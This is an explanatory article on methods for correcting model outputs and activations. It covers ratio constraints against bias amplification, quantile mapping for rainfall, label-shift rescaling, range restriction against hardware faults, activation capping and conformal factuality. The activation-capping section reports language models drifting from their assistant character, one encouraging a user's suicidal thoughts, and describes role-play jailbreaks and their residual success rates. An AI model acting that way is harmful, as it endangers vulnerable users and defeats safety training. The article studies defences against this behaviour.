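Suppose a rule requires predicted heart rates to be between 40 and 100. A model correctly predicts 90 for nine patients but predicts 130 for a tenth, whose true rate is 100. If the available adjustment shifts all ten predictions equally, a shift of −30 satisfies the rule and corrects the tenth prediction, but it lowers the other nine to 60 and raises the total squared error from 900 to 8,100. Clipping would correct the tenth prediction without changing the others. If one of the nine patients had a correctly predicted rate of 60 instead, the shift would lower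 that prediction to 30, and no equal shift could satisfy the rule for all ten patients.

A real network has many scales and shifts, so adaptation can usually find a less damaging adjustment. But every adjustment that satisfies all the rules has a rule loss of zero, whatever its effect on accuracy. The loss also penalises the 2% of correct values outside the bounds, so with enough adjustable parameters and steps, adaptation would change those values too.

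An operator can adapt the model first and then clip any outputs that are still out of bounds, which guarantees that the final outputs satisfy simple interval rules. Clipping can't correct outputs that adaptation made worse but left within the bounds, so the operator still needs some labelled cases to compare the combined method with clipping alone.

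## Correcting many predictions together

Clipping can't enforce a batch-level constraint, such as one of SQRL's minibatch rules, because no single prediction breaks it. Suppose a rule requires 28% to 38% of the cooks in a set of photographs to be men, and a model labels 16 of 100 cooks as men. Each "woman" label is allowed on its own, and changing any 12 of those 84 labels to "man" would satisfy the rule, whether or not the 12 photographs show men. A method that enforces such a rule therefore has to choose which predictions to change.

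### Keeping ratios close to the training data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that names the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training data but only 16% of the cooks in the model's predictions. To reduce this exaggeration, which they call bias amplification, they imposed a corpus-level constraint on each of 212 activities:

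b* − γ ≤ M / (M + W) ≤ b* + γ

M and W are the numbers of men and women the model predicts for the activity, b* is the share of men in the training data, and γ is a margin of 0.05. For cooking, the limits are 28% and 38%.

The best solution is the set of labels with the highest total score that satisfies every constraint. Finding it directly is hard because the constraints link all the images. Lagrangian relaxation replaces each constraint with an adjustable penalty, so that the program can again label each image separately:

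1. Give each constraint a multiplier λ, set it to zero, and label every image with its highest-scoring answer.
2. Measure each violation. For the lower limit on cooking, this is 0.28 × (M + W) − M, which is positive when there are too few men.
3. Add the violation times a small step size (0.1) to the multiplier, but never let the multiplier fall below zero.
4. Label every image again, after subtracting the penalties from the scores. Here the penalty raises the score of "man" by 0.72λ and lowers that of "woman" by 0.28λ, so "man" gains λ on "woman" in every cooking image.
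5. Repeat from step 2 until all the constraints hold, or for at most 100 rounds.

Suppose the model labels the cook as a man in one of ten cooking images. In the other nine, "woman" scores higher than "man" by 0.1 in one image, 0.3 in another, and more than 0.5 in the rest.

| Round | λ | Men | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3 | −0.2 |

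The program switches the labels with the narrowest leads, without any new evidence about those images.

If the constraints hold and the multipliers have stopped changing, no other labelling that satisfies the constraints has a higher total score. The penalties on the chosen labelling then add up to zero, while those on any other allowed labelling are zero or less. If another allowed labelling had a higher score, the program would therefore have selected it in step 4.

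Stopping as soon as the constraints hold gives a slightly weaker guarantee. In the example, the total score is within 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.07, of the best possible. More rounds would not help, because λ would fall back below 0.3 and the third person labeled a man would be labeled a woman again. The guarantee also covers only the model's own scores, which may be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on activities and on a second task, recognising objects in pictures of men and women. The results on the test sets were:

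| Measure | Activities, before | Activities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios outside the margin | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Average amplification (percentage points) | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy score | 24.14 | 24.01 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

Amplification fell by between 40% and 48%, but many ratios stayed outside the margin. The share of men among cooks rose from 16% to 20%, well short of the 28% minimum. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the bias lies in the images themselves, so an adjustment that ignores the image can't easily remove it.

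Even perfect labels would probably produce dozens of violations across the 212 activities, because the test set has only about 57 images per activity. If the true share of male cooks were 33%, a random sample of 57 images would fall outside the limits about 40% of the time.

The nearly constant accuracy is reassuring, but it suggests that the method did not find the men the model had missed. If most of the switched labels had been right, accuracy should have risen.

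### Constraining probabilities instead of answers

Part of the amplification comes from forcing the model to give one answer. Suppose 67% of the cooks in the training data are women, and the model assigns "woman" a probability of 67% for each of 100 cooks. Choosing the more likely answer every time labels all 100 as women.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, therefore applied the constraints to the probabilities. Posterior regularisation finds the probabilities q that satisfy the constraints and differ least from the model's own probabilities p, as measured by the KL divergence. The solution has the form

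q(y) = p(y) × exp(−λ · φ(y)) / Z

Here φ(y) is the contribution of answer y to each violation, λ contains the multipliers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a cooking image, the formula multiplies the odds of "man" by e^λ. With λ = 0.69 the odds double, so a probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 33% (1 to 2).

On the activity task, this reduced the number of violated constraints from 109 to 5 and the average amplification in the probabilities from 3.2 percentage points to −0.5. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. But amplification in the top answers fell only from 9.7 to 6.7 points, because the model still had to output one answer per image. An operator therefore gets nearly all of the benefit by passing on the probabilities, but only about a third by passing on just the top answers.

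### Quantile mapping

Weather forecasters correct the distribution of a number in a similar way. Weather models often predict drizzle too frequently and heavy rain too rarely. Quantile mapping replaces each forecast x with

x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x))

F_model(x) is the share of the model's past forecasts that were no higher than x. F_obs⁻¹ converts that share into the corresponding amount of measured rain. In an example from *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2026), forecasts of about 4 mm/h are as rare as measurements of about 6 mm/h. If 99.9% of past forecasts were no higher than 4 mm/h and 99.9% of measurements were no higher than 6 mm/h, the mapping turns every forecast of 4 mm/h into 6 mm/h.

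The corrected forecasts then have the same distribution as the measurements, but each one can still be wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that 6 mm/h does not always fall when the model predicts 4. The table shows four days of rain in millimetres:

| Day | Forecast | Mapped forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The mapped forecasts contain exactly the measured values, 0, 2, 6 and 8, but on the wrong days, and the total squared error rises from 58 to 80. The mapping can't correct the order because neither F_model nor F_obs⁻¹ ever decreases as its input grows, so a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. Day 4, for example, has the highest forecast both before and after the mapping.

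Making a good forecast vary as much as the weather can also make it less accurate. A forecast that minimises squared error varies less than the weather because it averages over the possible outcomes. Let σ² be the variance of the measurements and r the correlation between forecast and measurement. The best forecast has a mean squared error of (1 − r²)σ². Stretching it to match the weather's variance raises the error to 2(1 − r)σ², which is larger by a factor of 2/(1 + r). At a correlation of 0.6, the increase is 25%.

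Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026), in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, measured this trade-off with a neural network that estimates daily rain over West Africa. Quantile mapping removed the network's average shortfall of 0.85 mm a day but increased its root-mean-square error from 8.61 to 9.96 mm. The corrected network detected 35% of heavy rain (over 40 mm a day), up from 20%, but 72% of its heavy-rain predictions were false alarms, up from 53%. For every 100 cases of heavy rain, it made 15 more detections and about 67 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile for flood warnings but not for planning irrigation.

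Mapping helps individual forecasts most when the model has a large systematic error. In *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*, Otero, Özer and colleagues (2026) applied it to European soil moisture forecasts that were consistently too wet. Mapping reduced the mean absolute error from 0.0843 to 0.0197 cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil, but this was still larger than the error from assuming that soil moisture would not change, which was 0.0172.

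In East Africa, quantile mapping improved the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, but two other corrections did better. One was a neural network that also uses weather variables other than rain. The other, isotonic distributional regression, estimates the range of rainfall that tends to follow a given forecast rather than a single corrected amount. Cooper and colleagues also applied quantile mapping to the neural network's output. This corrected the frequency of heavy rain but worsened the overall score for probability forecasts.

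### Extremes beyond the record

The usual, empirical version of quantile mapping takes F_obs directly from past measurements, so it can't return a value above the highest one on record. If the highest measurement is 120 mm, a forecast of an unprecedented storm is corrected to at most 120 mm.

Sagna and colleagues set the limit lower still. They capped the forecasts by replacing every value above the model's 99th percentile with the observed 99th percentile. After mapping, the network predicted more than 100 mm a day only 74% as often as the satellite record showed. But multiplying all higher values by a constant ratio instead gave larger errors. In a test on a standard rainfall dataset, the root-mean-square error was 10.72 mm without mapping, 11.70 mm with the cap, and 17.54 mm with the constant ratio.

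Another option is to fit a mathematical curve to the measurements and use it to extrapolate. *Seasonal bias-correction of daily precipitation over France using a stitch model* (Ear, Di Bernardino and colleagues, 2025) found that this usually works but can fail badly. At one location, a curve designed for extremes overestimated the highest rainfall by almost 1,000 mm. The paper's method tests where each curve fits, and uses another curve or the recorded values where it doesn't. This reduced the average error at that location from 25.6 to 1.1 mm, compared with 3.3 mm for the empirical version. Across France in winter, the median error was 0.61 mm, barely better than the empirical version's 0.64 mm. These errors measure the difference between the overall distributions of corrected and recorded rainfall, not the accuracy of each day's forecast.

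A correction fitted to past data may be less accurate as the climate changes. In *Physics-Constrained Generative Machine Learning-Based High-Resolution Downscaling of Greenland's Surface Mass Balance*, Bochow, Hess and Robinson (2025) fitted a related correction to data from 1950 to 2015. The corrected projections still underestimated melting at the end of this century.

### Rescaling probabilities to new class shares

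Classifiers need a similar correction when some classes become more common. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sorts customer messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. The classifier's probabilities still reflect the old share. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the formula for correcting them:

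new p(k | x) = p(k | x) × w_k / Σ_j p(j | x) × w_j, where w_k = new share of class k / old share of class k

Suppose the classifier gives a message a 30% chance of being a complaint. The weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for complaints and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for other messages. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 1.2 and 0.47, so the corrected probability of a complaint is 1.2/1.67, or 72%.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem if only the class shares have changed. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls this label shift and states the assumption that inputs within each class look the same as before. If customers complain about the outage in words they never used before, the assumption fails and the corrected probabilities may be wrong.

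The bank may not know the new share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a method by Saerens and colleagues that estimates it from the predictions themselves:

1. Start with the old shares.
2. Rescale every prediction with the formula.
3. Average the rescaled predictions to get new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Suppose the classifier gives 40 of 100 messages a 70% chance of being complaints and the other 60 a 2% chance. The estimated share of complaints starts at 10%, rises to 29%, 40% and 44% over the next three rounds, and eventually settles at 46%. This procedure is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that the procedure recovers the true shares under label shift, given the full distribution of new inputs and exact probabilities.

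Classifiers' probabilities are often inaccurate, and EM can then make the predictions worse. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) traces part of the problem to the class shares EM starts from. Suppose 60% of sentences are neutral but a classifier's probabilities for "neutral" average only 41%. If EM starts from the true 60%, it treats the classifier's underestimate as a drop in neutral sentences, even though their share hasn't changed. Starting from the classifier's 41% average avoids this.

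Language models used as classifiers have no class shares from training for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues also started EM from the model's average prediction, which they call the implicit prior. They tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for a list of options. They changed the class shares in five test sets and measured the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. EM lowered this error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but starting from the true class shares instead raised it on both. EM had no clear effect on the other three sets.

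Most of Jev's miscalibration was unrelated to the change in shares. On hate speech, EM reduced the error from about 27% to 25%, whereas recalibrating on labelled examples before applying EM reduced it to 7%. Rescaling also can't raise a probability of zero, which Jev assigned to the correct label in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset. An operator who has labelled examples should therefore recalibrate first.

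### When one result depends on the rest of the batch

If the operator estimates the class shares from each batch, a person's result depends on who else is in it. Suppose an insurer uses this method to detect fraud, and a claim has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. In an ordinary batch, where the estimated share of fraud is 10%, the claim would keep that probability and the insurer might pay it. In a batch where the estimated share is 40%, the probability would rise to 72% and the insurer might investigate, even though the claimant did nothing differently.

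The effect can be large in small batches. *GRAFT* (2026) corrects an image classifier with 1,000 classes in batches of 64. If 16 images in a batch seem to belong to one class, the method's starting estimate for the next image makes that class over thirty times more likely than a class that seems absent from the batch. Unbalanced batches can also harm test-time adaptation.

One reply is that the other cases may be evidence about the case being predicted. A cough is more likely to be flu during a flu epidemic, so a doctor who ignored the epidemic would make worse diagnoses. This justifies using the class shares when the aim is to estimate a fact and the shares really have changed, but it does not justify switching someone's label just to meet a required ratio.

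The operator can also learn the correction from a large reference set in advance and apply it unchanged, so that identical inputs receive identical results. Once Zhao and colleagues' multipliers or Jia and colleagues' probabilities are fixed, the program labels each image separately. A quantile map fitted to past data corrects every later forecast of 4 mm/h in the same way, and rescaling to a known class share does not require a batch.

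But a fixed correction can't guarantee the ratio in every batch. Ten copies of the same photograph would all receive the same label, so the share of men would be either 0% or 100%. To guarantee the ratio in every batch, an operator has to treat identical cases differently.

The rule that men make up 28% to 38% of cooks works poorly on small batches. If 33% of cooks are men, a random batch of ten correctly labelled photographs satisfies the rule only when it contains exactly three men, which happens about 26% of the time. Enforcing the rule on the other batches would introduce errors. With 1,000 photographs, correct labels satisfy it about 99.9% of the time, and any one person has little influence on the share.

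### Choosing the target

All these methods need a target, and the share in the training data is not always the right one. Zhao and colleagues' constraints stop the model from exaggerating a skew in the training data, but a model that met every constraint perfectly would still reproduce that skew. In their data, shopping and washing appear more often with women, and driving and coaching more often with men.

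Setting the target for cooking to 50% instead would force at least 17 wrong labels if 33 of 100 photographs show men. When the task is to describe what is in a picture, the target should be the actual share of men in the pictures the model will be used on, however unequal that is. Getting a more equal balance without adding wrong labels requires choosing different pictures.

Decisions about people are different, because past shares may reflect how the decision-makers behaved. If a company's managers rejected qualified women for years, a constraint learned from their decisions would require the model to keep rejecting them. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the share of women accepted, but would not correct for the managers' behaviour. Someone has to decide whether to constrain that share and, if so, what it should be, and take responsibility for the choice.

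Sometimes it's unclear whether an imbalance is real or a model error. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and assigns too little probability to some classes because of their names, such as an aircraft variant listed without its manufacturer. Its method prepares two targets, the model's own class shares and equal shares. It then relabels the images starting from equal shares and measures how much of the original imbalance returns. If more than half returns, the method treats the imbalance as real and keeps the model's shares. Otherwise it uses equal shares. This can detect a bias caused by the names, but it can't determine whether anyone wants to preserve a real imbalance.

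## Limiting internal values to their usual range

All the rules so far constrain something an operator can measure in the output, but some outputs have no suitable property to measure. A network that steers a car may correctly output almost any angle, depending on the road. No simple statistic separates a good reply to a distressed person from a harmful one. In such cases, an operator can record the usual range of the network's activations, the values it computes on the way to its output, and keep new activations within that range. This can change the output because the network computes it from those activations.

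Limiting activations to their usual range does not guarantee that the output is right. Suppose a network's last step computes a steering angle as 20 × h₁ − 15 × h₂, where both activations normally lie between 0 and 10. If h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 2, the angle is 50 degrees. A hardware fault that adds 1,024 to h₁ would make it 20,530 degrees. Clipping h₁ to 10 reduces this to 170 degrees, so both activations are back in their usual range, but the car still turns much too sharply. The limits also keep the angle between −150 and 200 degrees, but that range is too wide to be useful.

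### Ranger

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a method that uses such limits to correct errors caused by hardware faults. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a processor while a network is running, and the program then continues with a wrong number. If this makes the output wrong and nothing signals the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. In one test, a flipped bit changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger corrected it to 156.91. A fixed limit on the output would not have caught the error, because −46.47 degrees is also a possible steering angle.

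The damage depends on which bit flips. One flip might change a 2 to a 3, and another might change it to 1,026. Networks tolerate small errors, so the harmful faults are mostly the large ones, which a range check can catch. Ranger works as follows:

1. Run a random 20% of the training data through the network and record the range of values at each activation function, the step that determines how strongly a neuron responds.
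2. Clip values to that range after each activation function, and again after any following step that should not enlarge them, such as one that picks the largest of several values.

Clipping between activation functions, as well as at them, keeps a large faulty value from spreading. Suppose the highest normal value is 10 at one activation function and 1,000 at the next. Between them, one step picks the largest of several values, which is 2, and another copies it to many neurons. If a fault turns the 2 into 1,026 and the program clips only at the next activation function, all those neurons end up at 1,000. If the program also applies the earlier limit of 10 right after the faulty step, they end up at 10.

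Chen and colleagues injected thousands of random faults into each of eight networks, one per run, using ten inputs that the network normally handled correctly. Ranger cut the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in six image classifiers, and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two steering networks. It increased computation by 0.53%. The tests excluded faults in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help because a wrong value goes almost directly into the output. Chen and colleagues suggest computing that small layer twice instead.

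Ranger cut corrupted outputs from 24.98% to 0.49% in the Comma steering network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in Dave, the other steering network. These figures average 22.70% before and 3.92% after, which doesn't match the published steering average. The published "before" figure does match if the original Dave is replaced with a retrained version, which had a rate of 22.54%. The original computes its angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large one. For example, a change from 0 to 1 becomes 45 degrees. The retrained version outputs degrees directly. An operator who can't retrain Dave would still have 7.35% of outputs corrupted after applying Ranger.

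Ranger did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks when there were no faults. For the classifier VGG16, only 5 of 50,000 new images produced a value beyond the recorded limits. This is close to what the formula for tolerance limits predicts. The limits came from 186,056 images, so a new image should have about a 1 in 186,057 chance of exceeding the recorded maximum at a given activation function. With 13 such functions and 50,000 images, that gives about 3.5 cases.

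### Choosing a tighter limit

Ranger normally uses the highest value it has recorded. A lower limit catches smaller faults but also clips more normal values. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on the retrained Dave network, without faults:

| Upper limit on activations | Root-mean-square error (degrees) | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.07 | 2.65 |
| Highest recorded value | 6.07 | 2.65 |
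| 99.9th percentile | 8.57 | 2.88 |
| 99th percentile | 12.37 | 4.08 |
| 98th percentile | 13.94 | 4.88 |

With the limit lowered to the 99.9th percentile, 0.27% of faults turned the wheel by more than 120 degrees, down from 2.23%. The root-mean-square error rose by 41% but the average error by only 9%, so most of the added error must come from a few frames. These frames may show sharp bends, if large activations signal sharp turns.

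The percentiles refer to single activations, not whole images. If a layer computes 30,000 values per image, about 30 exceed the 99.9th percentile on average, so even a limit that high can affect nearly every output.

The value of a lower limit depends on how often faults occur. Lowering the limit from the highest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile raises the average squared error on fault-free frames from 36.8 to 73.5, but prevents a turn of more than 120 degrees in about 2% of faults. Even if each of those turns were an error of 180 degrees, faults would have to occur in about one frame in 17 before the lower limit reduced the average squared error. Real faults are much rarer, so the highest recorded value is the better limit unless one such turn is far more harmful than its squared error indicates.

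### Clipping or zeroing

A program can set an out-of-range value to zero instead of clipping it to the limit. The better choice depends on why the value is out of range. Suppose the limit is 10. If a fault has turned a 2 into 1,026, clipping leaves an error of 8 and zeroing leaves an error of 2. If the value is a correct 12, clipping leaves an error of 2 and zeroing leaves an error of 12.

Chen and colleagues tried setting out-of-range values to zero in VGG16 without faults. Of five inputs with normal values above the limit, three received wrong labels, whereas clipping had not reduced accuracy. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because an unusually large activation may be the main evidence for a label. The researchers also tried replacing out-of-range values with random ones between zero and the limit. This left accuracy unchanged in a test with 1,000 faults, but they preferred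 clipping for safety-critical systems because it is more predictable.

*Error Resilient Transformers* (2026) sets out-of-range values to zero or clips them in Marian, a translation model. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, this raised Marian's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from nearly zero to over 52, or 98.8% of normal performance.

### Range limits in language models

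Ranger was designed for convolutional networks and works poorly on language models. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) injected faults into Llama2-7B while it solved mathematics problems. Ranger barely reduced the share of wrong answers, and the best of three earlier methods left it at 1.25%. One reason is that Ranger doesn't protect layers with no activation function after them, and language models have many such layers. Sun and colleagues found that a layer needs protection if there is neither an activation function nor a scaling step between it and the next linear layer, because those steps can shrink a large error.

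Recording the usual ranges is also harder because the training data may be unavailable, and recording took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on one processor. When Sun and colleagues instead used ranges from other datasets, such as tweets or programming tasks, to protect a model that answers reading questions, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81% even without faults. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 questions. When a single-bit fault occurs in an unprotected model, it corrupts the answer 0.92% to 3.03% of the time. Since most runs have no fault, poorly fitting limits would cause more errors than they prevent.

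FT2 avoids this problem by learning new limits for each prompt. It records the range of values in the vulnerable layers while the model produces the first token (a word or part of a word), scales that range, and clips values to it for the rest of the answer. This works because the model still has the prompt in its input when it produces later tokens, so the values are similar. FT2 clips out-of-range values instead of setting them to zero because language models normally produce some very large values. In the mathematics test, it reduced the rate of wrong answers to 0.19%. Across seven models and three datasets, it prevented 92.92% of corrupted answers and added 3.42% to the running time.

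Other methods record more than one range per layer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes DNA, a system that compares activations with their whole recorded distribution, which lets it detect subtler faults. *RangeGuard* (2026) handles memory faults, which Ranger relies on other hardware to correct. It stores a label with each number to show which range it belongs in. A single flipped bit in a critical position can seriously harm Llama-3.2-1B, but with RangeGuard the model worked normally with up to one flipped bit in a million.

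### Activation capping

Language models can also misbehave when the hardware works correctly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied models that drift away from their usual character as a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations, models stayed in character when helping with code but drifted when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a model encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

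To find where this character shows up in the activations, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for the model's normal answers and subtracted the average for the role-played answers. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points from role-playing towards the usual assistant.

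Activation capping keeps the activations from falling too low along this direction:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and τ is the lowest value allowed. The product h·v measures how far the activations extend along v.

In a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. If h = (1, 3), then h·v = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 below τ. Adding 2v gives (2.2, 4.6), whose product with v is 1.32 + 3.68 = 5. The component of h perpendicular to v doesn't change. If h = (4, 5), the product is 6.4, which is above τ, so h stays as it is. This is the same projection used to correct outputs, applied inside the network.

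Lu and colleagues calibrated τ on 912,000 answers, some given as the normal assistant and some as other characters. They tried setting τ to the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model, so after a 60% reduction, 26% to 35% would still succeed.

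Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests of ability:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, which tests general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8k, which tests mathematics (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence (171 problems)

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold. They then tried these settings on a few long conversations, where capping also prevented the harmful replies. For example, Qwen still agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

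A limit at the 25th percentile would change a quarter of the calibration answers, while a 98% bound would change 2%. Lu and colleagues report that the threshold is close to the average for the assistant's normal answers, so it may change an even larger share of those. If their values are spread evenly around that average, about half are below the threshold. The changes may well be small, but they would be frequent, whereas Anthropic's summary describes capping as a light touch that acts only outside the normal range and leaves most behaviour alone.

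The method also can't guarantee a harmless answer. When Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role and then asked harmful questions, its position along the Assistant Axis was only moderately correlated with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping along the direction in which the roles differ most prevented fewer harmful responses than capping along the Assistant Axis, although the two directions are similar.

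Lu and colleagues list several limitations. They tested no frontier models and no models that reason before answering, and most of the users in their conversations were simulated. The roles they used probably don't cover every character a model can adopt. They also doubt that a single straight direction fully captures the assistant, and they describe using the method in real products as an open challenge.

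In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) later reproduced the direction but found a problem with the threshold. They repeated the procedure on Qwen in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. Their English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, where 1 means identical. For the other languages, similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

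Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's normal state in each language with the English threshold. Only English was above it, so capping would change the model's average normal state in all 30 other languages, with the largest changes generally in languages that are rare on the web. The researchers did not test how this affects the answers. It could be harmless, since capping also changes many normal answers in English without lowering test scores. But nobody has shown this for Swahili, and Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

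They did test steering, which always pushes the activations along the direction, whereas capping does so only when they fall below a threshold. Across nine languages, a strong push towards the assistant cut harmful answers to a role-playing jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. This supports the claim that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't test capping.

### Reshaping the whole distribution

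Range limits ignore changes within the range. If fog halves all of a network's activations, none of them exceeds its maximum, but later layers still receive unfamiliar values. Adaptive quantile recalibration, the method of Mehrbod and colleagues, applies quantile mapping inside the network to correct such changes:

1. Before deployment, run 10,000 training images through the network. For each channel (a group of activations that detect the same feature), store the percentiles from 0 to 100 of the values leaving the normalisation layer.
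2. In use, compute the same percentiles for each new batch.
3. Replace each value with the one at the same position in the stored distribution.

For a value x between the batch percentiles tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁, with stored percentiles sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, the new value is

sᵢ + (x − tᵢ) / (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ)

Suppose the 50th and 51st percentiles are 1.0 and 1.2 in the batch and 2.0 and 2.4 in the stored data. A batch value of 1.05 is a quarter of the way from 1.0 to 1.2, so it becomes 2.1, which is a quarter of the way from 2.0 to 2.4.

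Recalculating the mean and standard deviation can undo a uniform shift or stretch, but not a change that compresses large values more than small ones. Mehrbod and colleagues proved, for a simple network, that matching quantiles recovers the original activations exactly if the change preserves the order of values within each channel and both distributions are known exactly. Real corruptions may not preserve the order, and a batch gives only estimates of the distributions. The proof also assumes that, without the corruption, the batch would have the same distribution as the training data, which is false if, for instance, every picture in the batch shows a dog.

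They tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and other corruptions. The rivals included recalculated statistics, Tent and SAR, a more stable relative of Tent. With batches of 128 images, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Network | Mild, unadapted | Mild, recalibrated | Severe, unadapted | Severe, best rival | Severe, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
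| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 61.9 | 67.4 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 70.6 | 69.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained on more data | 71.3 | 73.9 | 40.6 | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Vision transformer, trained from scratch | 66.6 | 67.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

In the network with batch normalisation, recalculating the mean and standard deviation raises accuracy on severe corruptions to 32.5%, and matching the full distribution adds only 1.2 points. Distribution matching is more useful for the other three networks, where recalculated batch statistics aren't available. Mehrbod and colleagues reset Tent and SAR after every batch, which put both at a disadvantage because they can normally build on earlier batches. Even so, SAR scored higher than distribution matching on severe corruptions in one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, with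 58.7% against 55.7%.

The effect also depends on the type of corruption. At medium severity, recalibration raised the accuracy of the network with group normalisation from 55.8% to 68.7% in fog but lowered it from 54.5% to 50.9% with Gaussian noise. This may be because fog affects all the activations in a channel in a similar way, while noise changes their order.

An operator may not know whether the inputs have changed, so the method should have little effect when they haven't. The drop from 70.6% to 69.0% on mild corruptions suggests that small batches can introduce errors, since the same network scored 70.8% with batches of 512. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reduces this problem in a related method by accumulating statistics over all the inputs seen so far. On uncorrupted images, that method changed accuracy by at most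 0.42 points.

The extremes of the distribution are the hardest part to match, because the highest value in a small batch is usually below the true maximum. Mehrbod and colleagues instead stored the average minimum and maximum of 1,000 random samples of 100 values, which raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7% with batches of 128. When they clipped the top and bottom 1% of values, accuracy fell to 3.4%, below the unadapted network's 19.4% on severe corruptions.

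The printed formula may be partly responsible, because it clips to the batch's percentiles instead of the stored ones and so leaves the clipped values on the wrong scale. But leaving the extreme values uncorrected also keeps them on the wrong scale, and that version scored 29.7%. The main damage therefore seems to come from erasing the differences among the largest and smallest activations. Dave's error also more than doubled when Ranger clipped its activations at the 98th percentile. The outputs of these two networks depended on information in the most extreme activations, although a limit that excludes 2% of values may be reasonable for a quantity such as the width of a car.

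## Removing parts of an answer until an error limit holds

An operator can correct a language model's answer by deleting parts of it. If a biography contains ten statements and two are false, deleting those two leaves a correct biography. The operator doesn't know which two are false, but can learn from labelled answers how much to delete to keep errors below a stated rate.

### Conformal factuality

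Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied split conformal prediction to this problem. The operator collects n calibration answers, has people check every statement in them, and chooses α, the acceptable share of answers that contain an error. The method then works as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims, which are short statements that a person can check one at a time.
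2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be true. In the main version, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and the score reflects how many of those answers contain the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the operator keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
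4. Sort the n thresholds and take the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
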